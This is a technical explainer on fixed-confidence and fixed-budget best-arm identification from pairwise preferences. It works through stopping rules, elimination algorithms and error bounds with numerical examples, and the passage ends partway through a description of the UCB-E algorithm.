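# Fixed-confidence and fixed-budget learning from preferences

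## What is fixed in advance, and what is left open?

Learning from preferences is a branch of machine learning in which a program works out what people want from their choices between options rather than from scores. A person picks one of two options, and the program collects many such picks and returns the option that seems best. The approach suits tasks where people struggle to score quality but can still choose, such as between two written answers to a question, two pages of search results, or two ways for a robot to move a cup.

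Each comparison takes somebody's time, and people disagree with one another and with themselves, so whoever runs the program has to decide when to stop collecting comparisons. They can Set a required reliability and continue until the program reaches it, or set the number of comparisons and accept the program's best guess when they run out. Bandit researchers call these settings *fixed confidence* and *fixed budget*. Statisticians have studied the underlying problem, finding the best of several noisy options, since the 1950s, as Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier recount in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014).

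### Two answers, 150 comparisons

Suppose that people compare two answers, A and B, to the same question. A is better, and a person picked at random prefers it with probability 0.6. Each answer is called an *arm*, a term that comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), and finding a good arm from noisy comparisons between pairs is a *dueling bandit* problem. In *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) write q for the probability that one arm wins against another, and measure how hard the two are to tell apart by the *gap*, Δ = q − 1/2, which is 0.1 in this example. They also assume that every comparison is an independent draw with the same q.

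The simplest learner makes N comparisons and returns whichever answer won more of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expectation, caps the chance that the majority points to the wrong answer:

P(error) ≤ exp(−2NΔ²)

If δ is the *failure probability* one is willing to accept, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for N gives N = ln(1/δ)/(2Δ²). For δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.1, this is 150 comparisons. If only 52 people in 100 prefer A, the gap Δ is 0.02, five times smaller, and N rises about twenty-five times, to 3,745.

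Hoeffding's bound is conservative. At a gap of 0.1, a direct calculation with the normal approximation puts the error after 150 comparisons below 1 percent, and about 65 comparisons would bring it down to 5 percent. Small gaps still require many more comparisons. By the same calculation, a gap of 0.02 needs roughly 1,690 to reach 5 percent error.

The learner does not know the gap Δ. Suppose it stops after 150 comparisons because someone guessed a gap of 0.1, but the true gap is 0.02. A then wins 78 comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. A shortfall of three wins is enough to level the score, so the learner returns the wrong answer roughly 31 percent of the time. The bad guess may well not show in the tally either. A score of 84 to 66 is one standard deviation above the mean for a gap of 0.02 and one below the mean for a gap of 0.1.

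### The two settings, stated formally

With more than two arms the learner also has to choose which ones to try. Kaufmann and colleagues split a strategy into a sampling rule, which picks what to try next, a stopping rule, which ends the data collection, and a recommendation rule, which names the arm to return. Under fixed confidence the user supplies δ, and the designer of the learner chooses all three rules. With τ for the number of comparisons at the moment of stopping, the task is:

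minimise E[τ], subject to P(returned arm is not the best) ≤ δ on every instance

Under fixed budget the user supplies N, which takes the place of the stopping rule:

minimise P(returned arm is not the best), subject to τ = N

An instance is one complete set of the unknown probabilities, and fixed confidence requires many comparisons because its guarantee must hold on every instance. A learner with δ = 0.05 has to be right 95 percent of the time whether the gap is 0.1, 0.02 or 0.001, where the Hoeffding count is about 1.5 million. It also needs extra comparisons because it doesn't know the gap in advance. The user therefore chooses the reliability without knowing how many comparisons it will take. If the user instead fixes a budget of 150 comparisons, the reliability can be anywhere from near certainty to a coin toss, depending on the unknown gap.

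Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, point out another difference between the two protocols. The fixed-budget learner has to return an arm, but it does not have to provide a *certificate*, meaning evidence in its own data that the answer is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) describes the contrast in terms of the designer's task, which is deciding when to stop in the fixed-confidence setting and allocating a given resource in the fixed-budget setting.

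Researchers can still compare the two by *sample complexity*, the number of samples that suffices for a given reliability. For a fixed-budget learner, Balagopalan and colleagues start from an error bound of the form F·exp(−N/H), set it equal to δ and solve, which gives N = H·ln(F/δ). The two-answer case is the same calculation with F = 1 and H = 1/(2Δ²). The analyst picks this δ afterwards, and the learner never receives it. Under fixed confidence, papers use the term differently. Kaufmann and colleagues bound the average of τ, while Balagopalan and colleagues bound a value that τ exceeds with probability at most δ. The second kind of bound does not limit how many samples are used in the runs where τ exceeds that value.

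The number H is the *hardness* of the instance. For arms that pay numerical rewards, where the gap is the distance from the best mean, the usual version is

H = Σ 1/Δ²,

summed over all arms, with the best arm's gap taken as its lead over the runner-up. Four arms with means 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 have a hardness of about 236. Move the runner-up from 0.5 to 0.58 and the hardness jumps to about 5,036, nearly all of it from the two arms at the top. A variant that Goldberger (2026) gives in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* takes a maximum in place of the sum: H₂ = max j/Δⱼ², where j is an arm's rank. It goes from 200 to 5,000 on the same change. Either way the number depends on the unknown gaps, so the learner cannot look it up before it starts.

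Failure probability counts every wrong answer equally, however much worse the returned arm is than the best one. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, prefer *simple regret*, the difference in value between the best arm and the arm that the learner returns. For the two answers, with the gap itself as the loss, 150 comparisons leave an average simple regret of about 0.0007 at a gap of 0.1 and about 0.006 at a gap of 0.02. Errors are far more frequent at the smaller gap, but each one loses less value. No gap pushes the average above about 0.007, because a gap small enough to cause frequent errors is also too small to matter much. A budget of 150 therefore guarantees a small average loss on every instance, but guarantees little about whether the answer is correct. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) calls simple regret an "unverifiable"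 measure because the learner need not verify that it has reached any prescribed level.

### What ε adds, and a muddle over names

Small gaps are also a problem for fixed confidence. If people prefer A exactly half the time, no finite number of comparisons settles which answer is better, and a learner that must name the winner could keep making comparisons forever. The usual remedy is to set an *accuracy*, ε, and let the learner return any arm that is at most ε worse than the best. This gives the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned arm is within ε of the best one.

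For two answers and ε = 0.05, 600 comparisons are enough whatever the gap. If the gap is above 0.05, 600 comparisons keep the chance of choosing the worse answer to at most 5 percent, and if it is 0.05 or below, either answer is acceptable. Setting an accuracy therefore limits the number of comparisons in advance. But the user has no guarantee of getting the better answer when the gap is 0.02, and unless the learner can stop early, it makes all 600 comparisons when the gap is 0.1, although 150 would be enough.

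In bandit papers, "fixed confidence" means that δ is given. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, use the phrase when ε is given. They study a learner that compares whole courses of action and returns a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each situation (a *state*). The two usages are closer than they look, because their PAC guarantees also contain a δ, which they don't mention when naming the setting. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* calls δ a "precision", which most readers would take to mean ε, so it is safer to rely on the symbols than on the terms.

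Xu and colleagues use ε both for the value lost by a policy and for a shortfall in win probability in the dueling-bandit algorithms inside their method. Some of those algorithms cannot start without the second ε. The paper's N is the number of *episodes*, or runs from start to finish. Each comparison takes two episodes, so a budget of 1,000 episodes allows at most 500 comparisons.

### Which arm is the best?

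With numerical rewards, the best arm is the one with the highest mean. Comparisons yield only a table of win probabilities, so we need a rule for picking the best arm from it. A *Condorcet winner* is an arm that beats every other arm with probability above one half. An arm's *Borda score* is its probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the others, and the Borda winner is the arm with the highest score.

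The Condorcet winner and the Borda winner can be very different arms. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) has an example in which arm c beats every other arm with probability 0.51, while arm b loses narrowly to c and beats all the rest every time. With ten arms, c is the Condorcet winner with a Borda score of 0.51, and b has a Borda score of 0.94. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) argues for c because people prefer it to every alternative. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* argues for b, which many users would rather have, and notes that the Condorcet winner depends on probabilities very close to one half. The choice also affects how many comparisons are needed. Confirming c's lead over a single rival takes about 15,000 comparisons by Hoeffding's bound at δ = 0.05, whereas the Borda scores of b and c differ by 0.43, so far fewer comparisons can separate them. In the preference tables that *Copeland Dueling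 Bandits* examines, the Borda winner and the Copeland winner (the arm that beats the most others, which is the Condorcet winner when one exists) overlap only about half the time.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Borda scores don't separate the answers either, since all three equal one half. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that majority cycles like this are exactly what a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, cannot represent, and that they arise under mild conditions. A language model's repeated choices can also form cycles, which *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*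 (2026) attributes to a mixture of several orderings, each coherent by itself. When no Condorcet winner exists, a learner searching for one has no correct arm to return, so its δ guarantees nothing, however many comparisons it makes.

Comparing policies adds a difficulty because chance affects each run. Xu and colleagues describe a policy that earns 1 in one run out of ten and nothing otherwise. Its average reward is ten times that of a policy that always earns 0.01, yet it loses nine comparisons out of ten, even when the judge makes no mistakes. They show that such policies can also form cycles. Their guarantees therefore assume that, of any two policies, the one with the higher average reward wins more than half of their comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in reward. Under that assumption, the policy with the highest average reward is the Condorcet winner.

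### Losses along the way

In both settings, the learner is judged by what it returns at the end. Much of the bandit literature is instead about keeping down the *cumulative regret*, the total loss from using inferior arms while learning. In the dueling version that Busa-Fekete and colleagues give, each comparison adds the average of the two arms' shortfalls against the best arm. If A is the best arm and B falls short of it by 0.1, each comparison of the two adds 0.05 to the regret, so 150 comparisons add 7.5. Comparing A with itself adds no regret but yields no information. Under fixed confidence or fixed budget, every comparison counts as one, whichever arms are in it.

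Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with two trials. In one, patients with a severe disease receive the treatments being tested, so each bad choice harms someone and cumulative regret is the right measure. In the other, a cosmetics firm tests several creams before selling one, and only the quality of the cream it sells matters. Comparing stored answers is more like testing creams, because a poor answer wastes only a minute of a reader's time.

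The two aims conflict. For three or more arms with yes-or-no rewards, Bubeck and colleagues prove that a smaller guaranteed cumulative regret forces a larger lower bound on the simple regret. The best algorithms for cumulative regret try each inferior arm only a logarithmic number of times, so their simple regret can fall no faster than a power of the number of rounds. Trying all arms equally often does better in long runs, because its simple regret falls exponentially. With a small or moderate number of rounds, however, Bubeck and colleagues found that some strategies built for low cumulative regret return a better arm than equal sampling does.

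## How does a learner given a confidence level know when to stop?

A learner given a confidence level but no budget must decide from the data it has collected so far whether to stop. Suppose it is comparing two answers, A and B. If it computes an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval for A's win probability after every comparison, and stops once the interval excludes one half, it will be wrong far more than 5 percent of the time.

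### Checking after every comparison

Suppose people like A and B equally well, so that any declared winner is a false alarm. After n comparisons, the usual test finds a significant difference when wins and losses differ by more than 1.96√n. A learner that tests once, at an n chosen beforehand, has about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If it tests after every comparison, the chance is 16 percent within 10 comparisons, 31 percent within 50 and 36 percent within 100, by exact calculation. A false alarm can come as early as the fourth comparison, if the same option wins all four. By 1,000 comparisons the chance is about one half. If the learner keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is certain, because by the law of the iterated logarithm the difference between wins and losses eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n.

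If the true gap is tiny instead of zero, the learner still stops because of noise almost every time and returns the wrong answer nearly half the time. Fixed confidence requires the guarantee to hold on every instance, so this rule's worst-case failure probability is about 50 percent.

An ordinary interval is valid at one sample size. A learner that may stop at any moment needs a *time-uniform* bound, one that holds at all sample sizes together. The simplest construction spreads δ over time. Comparison n receives the share δ/(n(n+1)), and these shares add up to δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval around the observed win rate with radius

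r(n) = √( ln(2n(n+1)/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true win probability lies inside the interval at every n. The learner can therefore check at every n and stop as soon as the observed rate differs from one half by more than r(n).

This protection requires more comparisons. At δ = 0.05, the radius shrinks to 0.1 after about 860 comparisons and to 0.02 after about 30,400, so the learner stops at roughly those points if the gaps are 0.1 and 0.02. The Hoeffding counts for a learner that knows the gap in advance were 150 and 3,745. Sharper bounds replace the ln n inside the root with ln ln n, but some extra comparisons are unavoidable. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, cite a theorem of Farrell's on normally distributed noise. The theorem implies that a test with a fixed error level and an unknown gap Δ needs an average of at least on the order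 of Δ⁻² · log log(1/Δ) samples for some gaps approaching zero.

### Successive elimination

With K arms, the learner can use the same kind of interval to decide which arms still deserve attention. Successive elimination does this in rounds. To draw an arm means to take one noisy observation of it. In a dueling bandit this can be one comparison with a random opponent, which makes the arm's mean its Borda score. (The opponents must include arms that the learner has already dropped, or the score would change along the way.)

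1. In each round, draw every surviving arm once and update its average.
2. After round r, put an interval of radius c(r) = √( ln(2K·r(r+1)/δ) / (2r) ) around each average. The extra K covers all the arms together.
3. Drop every arm whose upper bound lies below the lower bound of the current leader.
4. If one arm remains, stop and return it. Otherwise start the next round.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its arm's true mean in every round. The learner then never eliminates the best arm, because that arm's upper bound is at least its true mean, which is at least the leader's true mean, which is at least the leader's lower bound.

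The cost follows from the same intervals. The leader's lower bound is at worst 2c(r) below the best mean, and the upper bound of an arm with gap Δ is at worst 2c(r) above that arm's own mean. The arm must therefore leave once 4c(r) < Δ, which happens when r exceeds about (8/Δ²) · ln(2K·r(r+1)/δ). The best arm stays in as long as the runner-up does. Summed over the arms, the number of draws is of the order

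Σ 1/Δ² · log(1/δ),

apart from logarithmic factors in K and 1/Δ. Balagopalan and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, derive a cost of this form for an elimination algorithm that works in phases. Their bound for each arm is 64σ²/Δ², where σ² measures the noise, times the logarithm of K/δ and a doubly logarithmic term in 1/Δ.

The analysis uses the gaps, but the four steps do not. This example starts with the arms from the previous section, with means 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and then raises the runner-up's mean to 0.58. The table gives the number of draws at δ = 0.05 if every average equals its expected value.

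| Arm | Draws, runner-up at 0.50 | Draws, runner-up at 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.3 | 380 | 380 |
| Mean 0.4 | 940 | 940 |
| Runner-up | 4,370 | 144,160 |
| Mean 0.6 (best) | 4,370 | 144,160 |
| Total | 10,060 | 289,640 |

The learner follows the same instructions in both columns but needs nearly 29 times as many draws in the second. In the first, it uses fewer than the about 17,500 draws it would take to keep drawing all four arms until the runner-up is eliminated.

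### How few draws could be enough?

Ten thousand draws is a lot for an instance this easy. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, worked out how much of such a cost is unavoidable. Write μ for the true means and λ for any alternative set of means under which a different arm is best. A learner that is reliable on every instance has to be reliable under λ too, so before it stops it must have data that would be improbable under λ. One draw of arm a supplies d(μₐ, λₐ) of such evidence on average, where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data distinguish two distributions. If the learner spends a share wₐ of its draws on each arm, the hardest alternative is the one for which the evidence per draw is smallest. The best the learner can do is to choose the shares that make this minimum as large as possible:

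1/T\*(μ) = max over w of min over λ of Σ wₐ · d(μₐ, λₐ)

Garivier and Kaufmann prove that every learner that meets the δ guarantee on all instances with a single best arm, and stops with probability 1, satisfies

E[τ] ≥ T\*(μ) · kl(δ, 1 − δ),

where τ is the number of draws and kl is the divergence for yes-or-no outcomes. The last factor behaves like ln(1/δ) for small δ and is 2.65 at δ = 0.05. T\* has no simple formula. With normal noise it lies between Σ 2σ²/Δ² and twice that sum, so the Σ 1/Δ² of successive elimination has the right order.

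For the four arms with the runner-up at 0.5, T\* is about 220, treating the yes-or-no noise as normal with variance 1/4. The bound is then about 580 draws, and the best allocation gives the arms 46, 45, 6 and 3 percent of them. Successive elimination gives them 43, 43, 9 and 4 percent, which is almost the best allocation. Most of its excess draws come from the wide intervals in the stopping test.

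Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, aims to draw each arm in the right share and to use a tighter stopping test. After each draw, it computes the optimal shares as if the current averages were the true means, then draws the arm furthest behind its share. Early averages can be badly off, and an arm might then get too few draws to correct its average. So the algorithm also draws any arm whose count has fallen below roughly √t, where t is the total number of draws so far. Researchers have since applied Track-and-Stop to choosing among language models.

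To decide when to stop, it compares the leader a with each rival b. It takes the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting means that put a ahead, and divides it by the likelihood under the best-fitting means that put b level or ahead. The logarithm of this ratio is

Z = Nₐ · d(μ̂ₐ, m) + N_b · d(μ̂_b, m),

where Nₐ and N_b count the draws, μ̂ₐ and μ̂_b are the averages, and m is the average of the two arms' data pooled together. The learner stops when Z exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) for every rival. Suppose the two top arms have 1,000 draws each and averages of 0.6 and 0.5. Then Z is 10.1. With four arms, 2,200 draws in all and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 12.5, and the learner has to go on.

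Z grows by about 1/T\* per draw once the shares are right, so the learner stops when t/T\* reaches the threshold. In the example that takes about 2,800 draws, nearly five times the lower bound. The excess comes from the t inside the logarithm, which accounts for repeated checking. As δ goes to 0, ln(1/δ) outgrows ln t, and the ratio of the number of draws to the lower bound approaches 1. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰ the learner takes about 7,400 draws and the lower bound is about 5,100. Because the upper and lower bounds agree in this limit, Qin (2023), in *Open Problem*, regards the asymptotic number of draws needed for fixed confidence as fully characterised for instances with a unique best arm. Truong (2025), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima*, modifies the stopping rule to cover instances where several arms tie for best.

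Preference studies don't use a δ as small as 10⁻¹⁰, so the simulations at δ = 0.1 are more informative. Garivier and Kaufmann averaged 3,000 runs on arms with means 0.5, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.4. Track-and-Stop needed 4,052 draws, and an elimination algorithm with ordinary confidence bounds needed 9,590. Elimination with the likelihood-ratio test needed 4,516, so the better test accounts for most of the saving. The sampling rule mattered more on five arms with means 0.3, 0.21, 0.2, 0.19 and 0.18, where Track-and-Stop needed 1,406 draws and elimination with the same test needed 3,078. Elimination draws the last two remaining arms equally often, whereas the optimal shares for this problem are 34 percent for the best arm and 25 percent for the runner-up.

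### What a stop certifies

Garivier and Kaufmann prove that, for yes-or-no rewards, their stopping test keeps the probability of a wrong answer at or below δ whatever the sampling strategy. A poor strategy makes the learner slower to stop but doesn't weaken this guarantee. The proof requires independent draws with fixed probabilities.

Over many runs, the learner stops and returns a wrong arm in at most a fraction δ of them. This guarantee doesn't cover a selected subset of the runs. If someone abandons every run that is still going after 1,000 draws, and only half have finished by then, up to a fraction 2δ of the finished runs may be wrong. The guarantee also covers only which arm is best, not how much better it is. The lead at stopping tends to exaggerate the gap, since a lucky streak makes the learner stop sooner. To certify a Condorcet winner, the learner has to establish that one arm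 beats every rival, which takes extra draws.

### Runs that never end

The stopping time τ is random, so occasional runs can be extremely long even when its average is bounded. Balagopalan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing the Loose Brake*, object to both of the usual ways of stating how long a learner runs. Results like the one for Track-and-Stop divide E[τ] by ln(1/δ) and let δ go to 0. If E[τ] is roughly A·ln(1/δ) + B, this limit drops the constant B, however large it is. High-probability results put no limit on the slowest runs. They also use the same δ for correctness and for running time, although a user might accept a 10 percent chance of a wrong answer and still want near certainty that the study will finish.

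Successive elimination can take very long to stop on some runs. Balagopalan and colleagues ran it 1,000 times at δ = 0.01 on three arms with means 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9 and normal noise, and cut off any run that reached 30,000 draws. In every run they cut off, early bad luck had led the learner to drop the best arm. The two remaining arms were equally good, so the learner was comparing two arms with no difference to find. Under Balagopalan and colleagues' definition of correctness, such a run isn't an error, because it never returns a wrong arm. (Garivier and Kaufmann's definition rules it out by requiring the learner to stop with probability 1.) If runs that never stop have positive probability, the expected number of draws is infinite, even if the high-probability bound is good.

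Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, on some instances with a unique best arm, successive elimination has a probability of at least the order of δ¹¹⁸ of never stopping. They attribute this tiny bound to a loose proof. In 100,000 simulated runs, with δ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹, they found that a non-negligible share failed to finish. They also prove that KL-LUCB, which uses upper and lower confidence bounds to choose its draws, has a constant probability of never stopping. Allowing an accuracy ε prevents endless runs, but runs can still take on the order of K/ε² draws, or a million per arm at ε = 0.001. Track-and-Stop's forced draws guard against the same problem by continuing to collect data on an arm that looked bad early on. In their comparison of algorithms, Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether Track-and-Stop's stopping time also has a thin tail.

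Their first remedy, FC-DSH, restarts in phases, each with twice the budget of the one before. Within a phase it runs Sequential Halving, a fixed-budget method that repeatedly drops the worse half of the arms. It stops if the winner's lower bound is at least as high as the upper bounds of all the others. Otherwise it brings back every arm for the next phase, so an arm dropped through bad luck can still be selected. For large T, the probability that FC-DSH is still running after T draws is at most about exp(−T/H₂), up to logarithmic factors, where H₂ is the variant of hardness that takes a maximum in place of the sum.

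BrakeBooster, their second remedy, runs many independent copies of an existing fixed-confidence algorithm, each with a cap on its draws. If more than half of the copies hit the cap, it tries again with a different combination of cap and number of copies, and the total effort grows over time. Otherwise it returns the majority vote of the copies that finished. The vote shortens the tail because independent copies rarely get stuck at the same time. If each copy has at most a 1 in 4 chance of hitting the cap, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that more than half of 100 copies do so to about 4 in a million. Running 100 copies takes many draws, however, and Balagopalan and colleagues say they aimed to show what is achievable, not to improve practical performance.

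### Linear cost for comparisons

A dueling bandit with N arms (Wang and Ding use N for the number of arms, not a budget) has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, but a learner doesn't need to test them all if a Condorcet winner exists. It can run a knockout tournament, which has only N − 1 matches, and the result is right as long as the Condorcet winner wins its own matches. The learner can therefore allow a higher failure probability in the many early matches than in the few late ones. If it allows δ/2ʲ in each match of round j, the probability that the Condorcet winner is eliminated stays below δ. If the learner also knows the gap Δ, the whole tournament takes about (N/Δ²) · (ln(1/δ) + 1.4) comparisons, up to a constant factor. Dividing δ equally among all the matches would replace ln(1/δ) + 1.4 with ln(N/δ), which for 1,024 arms and δ = 0.05 is an increase from 4.4 to 9.9.

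Wang and Ding obtain a linear cost without telling the learner the gap. Their method, TREEASCENT, starts from an arbitrary arm and uses a fixed balanced tree over the arms to organise its tests. It needs a Condorcet winner, but the other arms may beat one another in cycles. Their bound on the expected number of comparisons is

C·N/Δ² · (log(1/δ) + log(1/Δ) + 1),

where C is a constant. The claim of O(N) cost, meaning cost at most proportional to N, thus treats Δ and δ as fixed. In simulations with cyclic preferences, the number of comparisons doubled when N doubled, as the bound predicts. TREEASCENT used 10 to 20 percent more comparisons than one of its own components run on all the arms. Wang and Ding attribute the overhead to its double purpose, since they also use it as the opening stage of algorithms that keep regret low.

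The Δ in this bound is the smallest gap between any two arms, including arms that have no chance of winning. If two mediocre answers are almost equally popular, a test between them can run for a very long time, although its outcome is irrelevant. Wang and Ding held the winner's gap at 0.30 and shrank the gaps among the rest, and each halving multiplied the average number of comparisons by about 4.6. Successive elimination got stuck on two equal arms only after an unlucky early error, whereas here near-ties among the losers require many comparisons even in ordinary runs.

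Wang and Ding can avoid these extra comparisons if the learner is given a number g that is no larger than the winner's smallest gap. The learner can then cap each test at ln(4/δ)/(2g²) comparisons, which is 220 for g = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05 for that test. Matches that involve the Condorcet winner are still reliable within the cap, while a match between two others may end either way. The log(1/Δ) term disappears, and the bound holds for every run instead of only on average. In the experiments, Wang and Ding used the true gap as g, and they leave open how a learner could find such a number.

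## How does a learner given a budget decide where to spend it?

The simplest plan for a budget of N draws is to split them evenly among the K arms and return the arm with the highest average. This is essentially the best plan with two arms, as Audibert, Bubeck and Munos point out in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2010), but with more arms it can waste most of the budget.

One of their simulations has 20 arms and 6,000 draws. The best arm has a mean of 0.5, the runner-up 0.48, and the other eighteen 0.37. An even split gives every arm 300 draws, so 5,400 go to the eighteen weak arms, each of which has less than one chance in a thousand of finishing ahead of the best. With only 300 draws for each of the top two, the runner-up finishes ahead of the best arm 31 percent of the time, by the normal approximation. If the learner could identify the top two in advance, it could give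 each 3,000 draws and cut this to 6 percent.

The hardness terms show the same waste. The error of an even split depends on K/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap, because it gives every arm as many draws as the closest rival needs. In this example, K/Δ² is 50,000, while the hardness H is only about 6,065.

### Dropping one arm at a time

The learner doesn't know which arms are weak, but it can find out cheaply, because large gaps show up after few draws. Audibert and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called Successive Rejects. It has K − 1 phases, whose lengths depend only on N and K:

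1. In phase k, draw every surviving arm until it has n(k) draws in total.
2. Drop the arm with the lowest average.
3. After the last phase, return the one arm that is left.

Apart from rounding, the draw counts are

n(k) = (N − K) / (L · (K + 1 − k)), with L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

In the example with 20 arms, the learner draws the first arm it eliminates 97 times and each of the two finalists 966 times. The runner-up then wins about 19 percent of the time instead of 31 percent.

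Audibert and colleagues prove that

P(error) ≤ K(K − 1)/2 · exp(−(N − K)/(L·H₂)),

where H₂ is max j/Δ², as before. The proof explains the odd phase lengths. By the end of phase k the learner has dropped only k − 1 arms, so at least one of the k worst arms is still in play. The best arm can leave at that point only if its average is no higher than that of every survivor, including this weak one. The gap between the two is at least that of the arm ranked K + 1 − k, so Hoeffding's inequality makes the event unlikely even after few draws. As the phases go by, the remaining gaps may shrink and the number of draws rises to compensate. The phase lengths keep n(k)·Δ² at or above (N − K)/(L·H₂) in every phase, and adding up the phases gives the bound.

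The bound describes how fast the error probability falls, but greatly overstates its size. For the 20 arms, the bound guarantees an error probability of at most 5 percent only from about 127,700 draws, while the normal approximation suggests that about 21,000 are enough. At 6,000 draws the bound is far above 1 and therefore uninformative.

Audibert and colleagues ran seven such set-ups with N roughly equal to H, and Successive Rejects clearly beat the even split in all of them. One set-up had nineteen equally bad arms, so H and K/Δ² were the same and there was no reason to expect a gain based on these hardness terms. They also criticise their algorithm as too static, because the learner keeps drawing an arm until the phase ends even if the arm falls hopelessly behind early on.

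### Dropping half the arms at a time

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced Sequential Halving, which needs far fewer phases. It divides the budget equally among ⌈log₂K⌉ phases. In each phase, it splits that phase's share evenly among the surviving arms, then drops the worse half.

Take K = 8 and N = 240. There are three rounds of 80 draws:

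- In round 1, eight arms get 10 draws each, and four survive.
- In round 2, four arms get 20 draws each, and two survive.
- In round 3, two arms get 40 draws each, and the learner returns the better one.

The next table sets the total draws per arm beside those of the other two methods.

| Arms, in order of elimination | Even split | Successive Rejects | Sequential Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 30 each | 14, 15, 18, 21 | 10 each |
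| Next two | 30 each | 27, 35 | 30 each |
| Last two | 30 each | 53 each | 70 each |

If the best arm has a mean of 0.6, the runner-up 0.5 and the other six 0.2, the even split returns the wrong arm in about 22 percent of runs and Successive Rejects in about 15 percent. Sequential Halving returns the wrong arm in about 12 percent of runs if it averages all 70 draws of each finalist, and in about 20 percent if it averages only the draws from the current round.

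Ten draws is very little evidence for discarding half the arms, but the best arm is eliminated only if at least half of the arms score as well or better, which takes several errors at once. In this example, it is eliminated in the first round about 1 percent of the time, or about 5 percent if the six weak arms are raised from 0.2 to 0.3.

*Revisiting Simple Regret* gives an error bound of the same form as before. The chance of missing the best arm is at most exp(−N/(c·H₂)), where c grows only logarithmically with K. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* proves that a learner that doesn't know the hardness can't avoid a factor like c.

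### From rewards to preferences

Both algorithms need a noisy number for each arm. As in successive elimination, one comparison with a random opponent can supply it, and the gaps in the bounds become gaps between Borda scores. Sequential Halving with eight answers and 240 comparisons then runs exactly as above. (If the learner has to choose an action in each of many states, it must also divide the budget among the states.)

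The learner returns the Borda winner, which need not be the Condorcet winner. In the earlier example with ten arms, arm b wins most often against random opponents because it beats eight arms by wide margins and loses only narrowly to c, the Condorcet winner. With 400 comparisons, Sequential Halving almost always returns b. A larger budget makes it even less likely to return c, so someone who wants the Condorcet winner has to change what the learner measures.

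A learner can spend its budget on contests among the surviving arms, as Brandt, Bengs and colleagues do in *Finding Optimal Arms in Non-stochastic Combinatorial Bandits with Semi-bandit Feedback* (2022), where the learner may query up to k arms at once. Their algorithm splits the surviving arms into groups of k, queries each group equally often, and keeps the arms that won most often in their own group. It can keep only the winner, drop only the loser, or keep the better half. When k is 2, all three rules give a knockout tournament. With eight arms and 240 comparisons split evenly over three rounds, each match would get 20 comparisons in the first round, 40 in the second and 80 in the third.

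Brandt and colleagues assume only that an arm's win rate within a group converges to a limit as the queries accumulate, and that one arm, the Condorcet winner for groups, has the highest limit in every group that contains it. The answers need not be independent draws with fixed probabilities, and an arm's win rate may depend on which other arms are shown with it, as people's judgements often do. If each group gets enough queries to bring its win rates to within half the relevant gap of their limits, the best arm survives every round, and the algorithm returns it with certainty. The speed of convergence is unknown, however, so the learner can't determine whether its budget was enough.

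The sufficient budget grows roughly in proportion to n/k for n arms compared in groups of k, apart from logarithmic factors and the budget needed to settle each group. Finding a generalised Borda winner takes a much larger budget in the worst case, because an arm's score averages over every group it could belong to. With 20 arms, each arm belongs to 3,876 groups of five but only 19 pairs, so the disadvantage largely disappears when arms are compared in pairs.

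Brandt and colleagues tested the method on software rather than people. The arms were 20 configurations of a program that solves logic problems, and a configuration won when it finished first. With a large enough budget, all three elimination rules found the best configuration more often than ordinary Sequential Halving, even though Sequential Halving had k times as many queries.

### Why the learner can't report its own error

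After the last draw, the user can't use the error bounds to calculate how likely the answer is to be wrong, because the bounds contain H₂, which depends on the unknown gaps. For example, if Successive Rejects has a budget of 1,520 draws and the arms have means 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the bound is 5 percent and the true error probability is about 0.1 percent. If the runner-up's mean is 0.58 instead, the learner follows the same schedule, but the bound is above 100 percent and the true error probability is about 26 percent.

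The learner could try to prove from the data that its answer is correct. With 479 draws for each of the two finalists, a Hoeffding interval that holds for all four arms in every phase with 95 percent confidence has a radius of about 0.08. The finalists' intervals therefore separate only if the observed lead exceeds 0.16. When the true lead is 0.1, that happens in about 3 runs in 100, even though the learner's answer is correct in 999 runs in 1,000.

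Estimating the hardness along the way doesn't solve the problem either. Audibert and colleagues have a second algorithm, UCB-E, which always draws the arm with the highest value of

average + √(a / number of draws so far).

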